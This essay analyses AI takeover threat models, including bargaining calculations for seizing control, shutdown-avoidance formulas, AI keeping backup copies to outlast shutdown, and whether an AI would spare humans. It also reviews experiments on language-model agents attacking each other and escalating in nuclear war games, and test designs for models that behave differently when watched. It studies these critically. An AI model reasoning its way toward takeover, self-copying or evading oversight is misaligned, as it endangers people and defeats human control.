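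They reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors and so become short of chips instead. That is possible, but people would have to survive until the reactors were running. They also expect people to remain better than AI systems at some jobs for longer than many assume, though not forever. Examples are jobs where training data is hard to get or where robots lack the touch of a human hand.

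Even if there is always some work worth paying people for, that work may change faster than they can retrain. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AI systems would have a reason to pay for the training, just as American companies invest in workers abroad. But an AI would do this only if the trained workers were worth more to it than the cost of training them plus the resources they used.

### Why people don't trade with ants

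People don't trade with ants, and sceptics sometimes cite this as a reason to doubt that a powerful AI would trade with people. Grace (2023) thinks the real obstacle to trading with ants is that people can't communicate with them, and that the usual explanation, that ants have nothing people want or that people could simply take it, is broadly wrong. Ants could be useful for cleaning inside narrow pipes, for instance, but nobody can explain the job to them or offer them sugar for it. People and AI systems can already talk to each other, so they could make deals that people and ants can't.

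Being able to talk doesn't guarantee that a deal is worth making, though. A builder who wanted the land under an anthill might still destroy it, even if the ants could offer to clean his pipes. Cooperation also doesn't always need language. Salib and Goldstein mention small fish that swim into predators' mouths and eat the debris from their teeth. The predator could swallow the fish, but a clean mouth is presumably worth more to it than one small meal.

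## When one side is far stronger or can be restored from a copy

A builder who wants the land under an anthill doesn't need to estimate his chances of winning. If the chess player were equally sure of victory, L would drop out of its calculation, because only the loser suffers it. If the attack also did no damage and used almost no equipment, d and c would fall to roughly zero, and fighting would be worth about 100 units, the full value of V. The only remaining term is a, the value of the best alternative. That alternative, the solar farm, is worth only 30, so the chess player would gain more by fighting.

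The danger of the fight no longer deters the chess player, but it could still keep the peace if *a* were larger. It might already have all the electricity it could use, gain more from the designer's batteries than from the dam, or care what happened to the designer.

The designer couldn't bargain for much either. When p = 1, the settlements that both sides prefer to fighting leave the designer less than d, the share of the supply that a fight would destroy. The designer would get less than a fifth of the supply if d = 0.2, and less than a thousandth if d = 0.001. Goldstein limits his study of war to AI systems of roughly human power for a similar reason. He writes that strategic models don't apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power approaches its limit. The bargaining model does still cover that case, and it implies that the weaker side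 gets almost nothing.

### A takeover that cannot fail

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) analyzes this extreme case for an AI that people might shut down. The AI earns a fixed reward in each period it keeps running, and each period carries a fixed chance that people switch it off for good. It can instead seize control once. The attempt always succeeds, but the AI uses up some resources and loses that period's reward.

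The table applies his formulas to a reward of 1 per period.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Value of staying peaceful | Value of seizing control, before its cost | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 | 99 | never pays |
| 0.90 | 1% | 9.2 | 9 | never pays |

An impatient AI stays peaceful even if it would lose nothing by taking over. A patient one stays peaceful if people are unlikely enough to switch it off, because the lower risk makes staying peaceful more valuable to it. Both results hold partly because control brings the AI nothing except safety. If control also raised its reward by a tenth, a patient AI that faced no risk of shutdown would still take over if it lost less than 8.9 by doing so.

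Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront people unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the attempt can't fail. If failure meant shutdown, the AI in the first row would need at least a 51% chance of success to make confrontation worthwhile, even if the attempt had no other downside.

Becoming overwhelmingly strong also uses resources. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, borrows an economic model of a "jungle", in which any agent can take everything from anyone weaker. If an AI is the strongest agent, it takes everything when more resources always help it, and leaves some when it reaches a point where it has enough. Gans then includes the resources the AI needs to gain its strength. Suppose people's holdings total 100, spread evenly from the weakest person to the strongest,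 and that overpowering the weakest share y of people uses 80y² in resources. The AI stops at 62.5% of them, because overpowering each further person would use more than that person owns. If overpowering people used half as many resources, the AI would take everything, so better technology could leave the strongest 37.5% unprotected.

### The argument from peaceful coexistence

A more hopeful argument starts from the observation that powerful agents seldom destroy each other, even when their goals differ. Some cooperate. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves roam near their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away. The monkeys' presence also helps the wolves find rodents. Others avoid each other. People and jellyfish can both do harm, but a diver finds it easier to swim somewhere else than to rid the sea of jellyfish. Most often, agents are indifferent to each other, as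 people are to most plankton.

According to this argument, a side keeps avoiding conflict as long as it loses less from a little more avoidance than from a little more fighting. Losses from fighting tend to grow as a war of destruction goes on, because desperate opponents adapt, sabotage and retaliate, and small groups have often badly hurt much larger ones. Rival gangs and rival companies therefore tend to divide a market or look for a new one. This kind of avoidance can still involve a lot of violence, as it does between gangs, but the violence stops short of destroying either side.

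Greater capability doesn't obviously upset this balance, because it makes both elimination and avoidance easier. An AI that needed energy could seize the electricity grid, but it could also invent a better way to collect energy, or share the grid to avoid a long struggle. An AI that wanted rare orchids could build robots to hunt for them or pay people to pick them. If capability alone favours neither course, the argument goes, people should expect AI systems to behave much as powerful agents have in the past. Disasters would still be possible, since an AI determined to reshape the Earth into a perfect sphere would ruin everyone on it, whatever its attitude towards them.

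The point about capability is good, because being able to destroy a neighbour is not a reason to do so, but the appeal to the past is weaker.

### Which encounters are comparable?

People live peacefully alongside plankton mostly because they want nothing the plankton have. Counting such cases as evidence of peace understates the danger to a species that is in the way. Suppose a growing city shares a region with 1,000 other species, 950 of which live where nobody wants to build. If 30 of the other 50 die out, the city has coexisted with 97% of its neighbours but wiped out 60% of those whose land it wanted. If an AI's industry could expand almost anywhere, the 60% figure would be the better guide to the risk people face. A count of living species also overstates how common coexistence is, because it leaves out the species that are already extinct.

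One concession in the hopeful argument is that human activity has badly harmed many rainforest plants and animals, though only incidentally. But the costs of conflict can't prevent incidental harm. A company that clears a forest has no L to fear from the animals in it, and their losses don't enter its calculation. An agent can likewise sincerely prefer to avoid conflict and still destroy a neighbour that it never counted as an opponent.

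An agent that avoids a rival also loses the value of whatever it leaves behind, and technology may not reduce that loss. Suppose eliminating the rival takes 100 units of effort and avoiding it takes 20, but avoidance also means giving up a resource worth 5.

| Capability | Cost of elimination | Cost of avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| 10 times greater | 10 | 2 + 5 = 7 |
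| 100 times greater | 1 | 0.2 + 5 = 5.2 |

As an agent's capability grows, the effort of eliminating the other side and the effort of avoiding it fall at the same rate. But if the contested resource keeps its value, the agent loses less by elimination than by avoidance once its capability has grown sixteenfold. Avoidance would remain the better option if the resource lost value just as quickly, perhaps because the agent found good substitutes. The hopeful argument for avoidance is therefore stronger when the two sides can live on different resources than when both need the same one, such as a dam.

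### When nothing fights back

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to test claims that powerful AI systems would leave people alone or prefer to trade with them. In their model, an agent spreads its resources over regions that can't fight back. More resources give it more actions to choose from, and the regions affect one another only through the agent's stock of resources. The agent picks the plan with the best final state across all the regions. Thorstad criticised the model for leaving out moral motivation.

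The proofs depend on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a way to get resources out of a region that eventually returns more than it uses. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy at first but the panels produce more later. If there is a cheap lunch in a region the agent doesn't care about, and the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every best plan involves taking resources from that region.

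A further theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region's condition. Suppose it can achieve 50 units of utility elsewhere without the region's resources and 58 with them, and the difference between the region's best and worst states is worth 5 units to it. It will still take the resources, because it gains 8 units and can lose at most 5. If that difference were worth 10 units, the theorem would no longer guarantee this.

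The agent therefore leaves a region's resources alone only if extracting them would take too much effort, if they wouldn't help it elsewhere, or if it cares enough about the region. Plentiful resources elsewhere don't give it a reason to hold back, because it can take those too. An AI that can keep building machines may be able to both seize the grid and invent a new energy source, though these usually appear as alternatives in the argument from coexistence. A diver has to choose between killing jellyfish and swimming elsewhere if he has only one free afternoon, but the AI may not face that kind of limit.

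A region's inhabitants aren't safe just because the agent cares about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy universe in which each region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a digit, permanently ruining it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. It wants ones. If there are enough zeros to convert elsewhere, it burns all the digits, or all but one, in a region it doesn't care about. In a region it cares about, it leaves at most one zero. Inhabitants who value their zeros lose nearly all of them in both kinds of region.

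The model can't properly represent resistance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that it can include other agents only if the main agent can predict how its actions will turn out, and that it can represent the agent's own death only crudely. Some resistance can be counted as resources the agent must use to extract others. A chess-playing agent that is sure to win a fight would benefit from using 10 units of resources to gain 80, but not if the designer's defences forced it to use 80. The model can't represent a 60% chance of victory followed by ruin, because the agent knows in advance what every action will do. The theorems describe what a sufficiently powerful agent would do to a region that can't stop it, but they don't show that any agent will become that powerful. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade may be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people as long as it isn't much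 stronger than humanity as a whole.

### An agent that can break down

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, objects that the model's agent knows everything, isn't made of parts and owns resources that never wear out. He thinks each simplification is harmless alone, but that together they hide the risks a real AI would run. It would need power plants, spare chips and people to fit them, and it might not know which distant factory it depended on. While gathering materials, it could take apart something it needed and find out too late. Neyer suspects that the AI's least risky course might be to look after the agents around it.

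An AI that was certain to defeat people could still face a very large c if winning wrecked the supply chain that kept it running. Neyer, who worked on data-center reliability at Google, adds that getting a robot to re-seat optical cables reliably is really hard.

Richard Ngo replied in the comments that this is a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually replacing people with machines. He also pointed out that many rulers who needed cheap labour have enslaved people instead of treating them gently. Neyer welcomed the first point and suggested one warning sign would be a sealed data center whose machines do all their own repairs. An AI's dependence on people may therefore protect them for a while, but it also gives the AI a reason to end that dependence.

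### What a backup changes

A backup copy can make attacking worthwhile even for an agent that isn't far stronger than its opponent. Suppose the chess player keeps a copy of itself, with computers to run it, somewhere the battery designer can't reach. It might then lose only 5 from a defeat at the dam, instead of 60. The break-even probability falls from 0.71 to (30 + 10 + 5)/(80 + 5) = 0.53. With its 60% chance of winning, the chess player now expects 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 5 − 10 = 36 from attacking, compared with 30 from the solar farm, so it attacks.

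A perfect backup would lower the break-even probability only to 0.50, because the chess player would still give up the solar farm and use up equipment by fighting, and a copy doesn't restore either.

The designer may have a backup too, which would make winning worth less to the chess player because the designer could return. A one-in-four chance that the restored designer would retake the dam has the same effect as the waiting third agent did earlier. It would raise the chess player's break-even probability back to 45/65, or about 0.69, close to its value before either had a copy.

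Backups make an agent bolder when it stands to gain by attacking, but they can make it more patient when its only motive is fear of being attacked. In an earlier example, a cautious chess player with 60 units faced an even chance of destruction next year, and preferred to strike first even though this would leave it with 25. If a backup would save 55 of the 60 units, waiting has an expected utility of 7.6 on the square-root scale, compared with 5 for striking, so the player waits.

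This all assumes that the copy survives and can act. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the companion website to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI would want copies elsewhere so that it could outlast the shutdown of the original. An opponent that expects this has a reason to look for the copies. If the designer wins and destroys the chess player's copy too, the chess player loses the full 60. At 60% odds of winning, a 27% chance of losing the copy is enough to make the solar farm the better choice again.

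A copy can also survive but be useless, because it can't play chess without a computer and the winner may control every computer that could run it. The chess player's L falls to 5 only if most of its machines, and not just its software, are somewhere safe. A copy in the same data center as the original competes with it for chips and electricity in peacetime and may be lost in the same attack.

Someone could also tamper with the copy, or it could change on its own. Neyer imagines two copies in separate data centers, each of which concludes that the other has developed a fault. A switch that lets the original turn off its copy doesn't help if the original is the faulty one. In the comments, Donald Hobson found it odd that an AI would trust people, whose goals differ from its own, but fear an exact duplicate of itself. He suggested that three copies could settle such disputes by majority vote.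 Ngo thought he would trust copies of himself far more than the rest of the world, though not completely. Hobson and Ngo are probably right about recent copies, but a copy that has run separately for years on different information is less certain to be an ally.

More capable offspring are riskier for an AI to create than plain copies. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on specialised AI systems. If a paperclip-making AI switched on a system that specialised in gaining power, that system would use every resource to gain more power, including resources the paperclip maker wanted for paperclips. The paperclip maker would foresee this and never switch that system on, for the same reason that people should hesitate to switch on the paperclip maker. The argument fails if the AI can give its offspring its own goals, because their strength would then not threaten it.

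L also depends on what the original wants. If the chess player wants games to be played, a copy that plays them serves its goal, but L stays at 60 if the player wants to play them itself, in this machine.

### How sure can the stronger side be?

Few agents could be certain of winning. Suppose the fight itself would cause no damage and use up no equipment, the prize is worth 100, the alternative is worth 30 and the chance of winning is 99%. Attacking is better than the alternative only if the agent would lose less than 6,900 by being defeated. That is a huge loss compared with one dam, but an AI that hoped to spread to other stars would have far more than that to lose, so even a 1% chance of defeat would be a serious matter.

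It might also struggle to get p above 99%. Goldstein's reasons for thinking that people would misjudge a war with AI systems also apply to the AI, which would have no past wars of this kind to learn from either. It could test itself in small clashes, but each one would warn its opponents.

However, the same caution can give the stronger side a reason to attack. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building a second one, because a rival might destroy it or force it to share resources. Suppose an AI has 10,000 units to lose. An attack with a 1% chance of losing them all has an expected loss of 100 units. If the AI leaves people alone, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that they build a rival that destroys it, its expected loss over 20 years is about 198 units. Attacking would then be less risky for the AI. People could change this calculation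 by making their AI projects easy to inspect, so that the AI could rule out a rival without attacking.

### The price of sparing people, and who might pay it

An AI with no rivals to fear could still harm people as a by-product of its industry, though it would probably give up very little by sparing them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

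Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, thinks a superintelligence wouldn't spare humans just because doing so would take little from it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap to light the Earth would lose it about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't pay for something he doesn't want.

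Humans would still be at risk even though most energy lies far from the Earth. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that if an AI encloses the Sun, the Earth freezes, whether or not the AI wants anything on it. An AI in a hurry might also want the planet's own resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on an average square metre stores another 100 million joules. Burning all of that matter would therefore yield about ten days' worth of sunlight, once, which would make little difference to a patient agent.

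Both sides of this dispute accept that sparing people would take a tiny share of an AI's resources. They disagree about whether the AI would have any reason to do it. Even a slight reason would be enough for it to give up a billionth of its resources, but without one it would not give up even that much. Redwood Research puts the chance that it would have at least a slight reason at about 85%. The AI might care a little about people because of its training. It might also expect to meet others who care, such as aliens who would reward it for having kept people alive, or suspect that it is in a simulation run by someone who rewards AI systems for sparing people.

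Such parties wouldn't need to be likely. If sparing people takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and a third party would reward it with a thousandth, then a one-in-a-million chance that the third party exists is enough for the AI to break even. But calculations with tiny probabilities are fragile, since an equally unlikely party might reward the opposite. One commenter on the Redwood post gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that the AI would care even a little. He doubted that many aliens would mourn humans so specifically that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for the loss.

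Redwood guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die, with about a 25% chance of extinction, though it calls this estimate very speculative. AI systems that were impatient or racing each other might not spare people even if they had a slight reason to. An AI could also keep people alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans.

A slight reason to spare people can be enough if an AI is otherwise indifferent to them, but not if it sees them as a threat. An AI that would give up only a billionth of its resources to keep people alive wouldn't accept a 1% risk of losing everything to do so. It could therefore kill people it considered a threat, even if it would prefer them alive.

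## What AI agents do when they can attack, and how to test their reasons

The chess player and the battery designer are invented examples, so they always do what benefits them most. Real AI agents might attack even when they would lose more than they gain, or hold back when attacking would benefit them. Researchers have begun to test what real agents do by giving language models the chance to attack each other, mostly in small simulated worlds.

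### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built such a world on a 30-by-30 grid. They modelled it on Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's 1996 simulation of simple agents competing for resources. Each agent is a language model that, at every step, reads a description of the squares around it and chooses what to do. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, and reaching a food square provides 50. Agents can also use 150 units to produce offspring, give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

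In a simulation with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared a lot of energy and occasionally attacked, while GPT-4.1-mini agents focused on reproducing and did not attack. In the harshest trials, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They ran these trials on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, then repeated them with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

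In a separate test, an agent was alone and had instructions to collect treasure to the north. In one version, the only route led through poison that the agent knew would kill it.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (standard instructions) | Obeyed when the route was poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
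| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations also fit six trials per model, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the standard instructions and in one of six when told it was a game. If being told this had no effect, a gap that large would still occur about 8% of the time. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that attacked 30% of the time would have about a 12% chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

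### Attacking without risk

The bigger problem is that attackers had almost nothing to lose. Nothing in the instructions indicates that attacking uses energy, risks injury or can fail, and an agent could attack and move in the same step. Some attacks may have failed, since one agent wrote that its neighbour had already attacked it. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour could give it about 20 more. Under these instructions, an agent loses nothing by attacking, even if it is defeated, and gains nothing by holding back, so the break-even probability is zero.

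An agent whose only goal was to survive longer should therefore have attacked every time. Five of the eight models never did, and fear of injury can't explain why. They may have been following a trained rule or concerned for the other agent. They may also have had no use for another 20 steps, since the instructions gave them no goal that surviving longer would help them achieve.

The study shows that when models aren't told of any risk, some will kill for a small gain and others won't. It therefore can't show whether the risk of injury deters an AI agent.

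GPT-4o attacked less often in the game version, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct. But calling the scenario a game could change a model's behaviour for other reasons, for example by making it draw on stories about friendly players. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked equally often in both versions.

The poison test is better evidence that some models avoid destruction. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always obeyed when the route was safe, but only a third of the time when poison was in the way. GPT-4o-mini obeyed only half the time even on the safe route. The test is weak evidence about conflict, because there was no opponent to fight.

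The two tests also provide little evidence for a single survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half the trials but walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to enter the poison but gave away energy it needed to stay alive.

### Have newer studies found the same?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all eight models. Nobody seems to have repeated the two-agent trials on models released in 2026, though two studies from that year used similar worlds.

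Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another superseded model, on a smaller grid. Each agent lost a fixed amount of food every turn. An attack used up one token, a currency in the game, and injured the victim. When the food loss was lowest, the agents made 76 attacks in one run and 85 in another, though neither Claude model in the earlier study had attacked at all. When it was highest, they made only 19, mainly because most of them soon starved. Attacks made up roughly an eighth of all actions at the lowest food loss and a tenth at the highest, so hunger didn't clearly make the agents more violent.

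In another of Pasichnyk's games, agents could reproduce with each other, and none attacked. He suggests that they avoided harming potential mates. If so, their rivals were worth more to them alive. However, this game also had a smaller grid and fewer turns, and he ran it only once, as he did most of his other settings.

In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on five small open models. The agents used energy for every word they generated and gained it by answering exam questions. In one version, they could also sabotage other agents using little energy. They rarely did so, even though running out of energy shut them down. Those told to maximise their own energy did sometimes give others self-serving advice. An agent can therefore avoid sabotage and still try to gain by disadvantaging its rivals.

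### Learning to attack

Language models bring habits from human writing into these worlds. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) shows what agents learn when they start without such habits. The study trained pairs of small neural networks on a game called Gathering. Each player earns a point for every apple it picks, and apples grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove its rival from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire at a rival is to have the apples to oneself.

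After training for 40 million steps, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly and much less when apples were plentiful. Agents that gave more weight to the future attacked more, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because they got better at dodging.

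Leibo and colleagues also varied how long a player stayed out after being hit, which they called the cost of conflict. Longer absences made the agents more aggressive. This is compatible with the idea that agents hold back when fighting would hurt them, because the penalty falls on the player who gets hit. A longer absence gives the attacker more time alone with the apples, so it raises both the gain from winning and the loss from defeat. The players also had no other orchard to go to. To test whether penalties deter attacks, an experiment has to impose them on the attacker.

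Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the programs that play it.

### Language models in nuclear crises

War games give models many more ways to fight or back down. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced its intentions, and then secretly chose an action. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

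At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. When one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. (A university press release, King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% for a much milder step. Both figures are in Payne's study.)

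The 95% figure makes the models sound more eager to use nuclear weapons than they were. In an average game, the two sides made a total of about 31 choices over about 16 turns. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 95% of games would include at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on LessWrong, calculates from Payne's data that even the most aggressive model chose tactical strikes or worse at most 11% of the time.

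The rules also favoured escalation. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Heavy fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model could wreck its own army and still win. Payne's instructions described one leader as afraid of looking weak and the other as a dangerous risk-taker. A model that escalated may have been playing the game well, and might avoid a fight if the damage counted against it.

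The LessWrong critique focuses on the game's accident rule, which gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more severe than the model intended and never made an action milder. Accidents caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action, and the game ended before it could respond. Payne reports this but still describes GPT-5.2 at one point as willing to start such a war. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* adds that the study had not been peer reviewed.

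GPT-5.2's behaviour is still useful evidence on why a model might hold back. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of cases and lost every match against the other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches against the others. Payne suggests that training on human feedback had given it a high threshold for violence rather than an absolute ban.

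The change is roughly what calculated avoidance would predict. A losing side with plenty of time can hope to recover, but just before a deadline it faces certain defeat unless it escalates. Other details look more like a trained rule. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept holding back even when it recognised that its rival was exploiting its restraint. When it did launch a large nuclear attack, it tried to limit the strikes to military targets. Payne's games can't separate the two explanations, because the games with deadlines also had different stories.

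### What makes a model escalate?

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a nuclear war game in which the models set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. Two countries with a border dispute avoided war, both before and after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that country to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the conflict turned nuclear.

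League and Dawson suggest that the goals a game sets may explain escalation better than the models' dispositions do. This would make sense for an agent that avoids war as a means to its goals, because an order to win the dispute makes the territory more valuable and a compromise less so. But they played only a few runs of each version and acknowledge that they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed model and one scenario, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

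*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, tests single decisions. It includes 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each version was given to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing no escalation (58%) of any model, but also the highest rate of choosing nuclear use (1.9%).

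All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, so a single answer doesn't reliably show what a model would usually do. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three of the models chose them more often when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding by Touchent that some models recommend nuclear strikes far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. The language doesn't change who would win or what the war would destroy, so it shouldn't affect a model that decides only by those outcomes.

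### How to tell a calculation from a rule

A better experiment would vary the agent's possible gains and losses one at a time. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) compared scarce, moderate and plentiful resources, but changing the supply affects several of these at once. More food makes the contested food less valuable and also gives an agent somewhere else to go.

An experimenter could use the dam as the setting, tell the agent to play as much chess as possible, and give it the figures from the running example: a 60% chance of winning, a loss of 60 if defeated, and a solar farm worth 30. The next table shows how the agent's choice should vary if it avoids conflict only as a means to its goal.

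| Setting | Value of attacking | Value of leaving | Agent that calculates | Agent with a rule against attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 14 | 30 | Leaves | Leaves |
| Chance of winning rises to 90% | 56 | 30 | Attacks | Leaves |
| Loss on defeat falls to 5 | 36 | 30 | Attacks | Leaves |
| Solar farm is worth only 10 | 14 | 10 | Attacks | Leaves |
| Loss on defeat falls to 5, but the two will meet again and trade, for a gain of 25 | 36 | 55 | Leaves | Leaves |

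Real models would probably fall in between. A model might attack in 10% of runs with the starting figures and in 30% when the loss on defeat is smaller. That would suggest that the possible loss deters it from attacking, but that something else does too. An experimenter would need about 60 runs in each setting for a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

A model that leaves in all five settings might be following a rule, but it might also be avoiding risk or getting the arithmetic wrong. To check, the experimenter could offer a gamble with the same odds, gains and losses but no victim, such as drilling for water. A model that drills but won't attack is avoiding the attack for some reason other than the odds, gains and losses.

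That objection could come from concern for the rival. To test this, the experimenter could keep the attacker's gains and losses the same but vary whether the rival dies or restarts unharmed from a backup. A purely calculating agent would make the same choice in both cases, as long as the rival couldn't retaliate. An agent that cared about the rival would attack more often when the rival would restart unharmed.

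The wording of the test also matters. Masumori and Ikegami got similar results when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate", but both phrases describe violence. If a model refuses to "attack" but agrees to "reassign" its neighbour's energy, with the same fatal result, it is probably following a rule about words more than one about harm.

### Role-play and knowing it is a test

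A language model may also be writing what a character in its situation would do. In Napoleonic war games that League and Dawson describe, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A test that puts a starving agent beside a helpless neighbour likewise resembles many survival stories, and the leaders that models played in Payne's study came with personalities. The reasons a model gives don't show whether it is playing a character, because it can write those in character too.

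The experimenter could put the same figures into several stories, including a dull one about two programs sharing a computer. Role-play is a less likely explanation if the model's choices depend on the figures in every story. If the choices change with the story instead, the experiment has measured how the model interprets the story.

A model that realises it is being tested is harder to test. If it expects its developers to retrain it for attacking, then attacking carries a further loss that the experimenter did not include in the instructions. An agent that avoids conflict only as a means to its other goals might therefore leave in every setting and look the same as one that follows a rule against attacking.

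The experimenter could vary how closely the agent seems to be watched. If attacks become more common when nobody appears to be watching, the agent was probably holding back partly to avoid the consequences. If they don't, the agent may be following a rule, or it may have guessed that someone was still watching.
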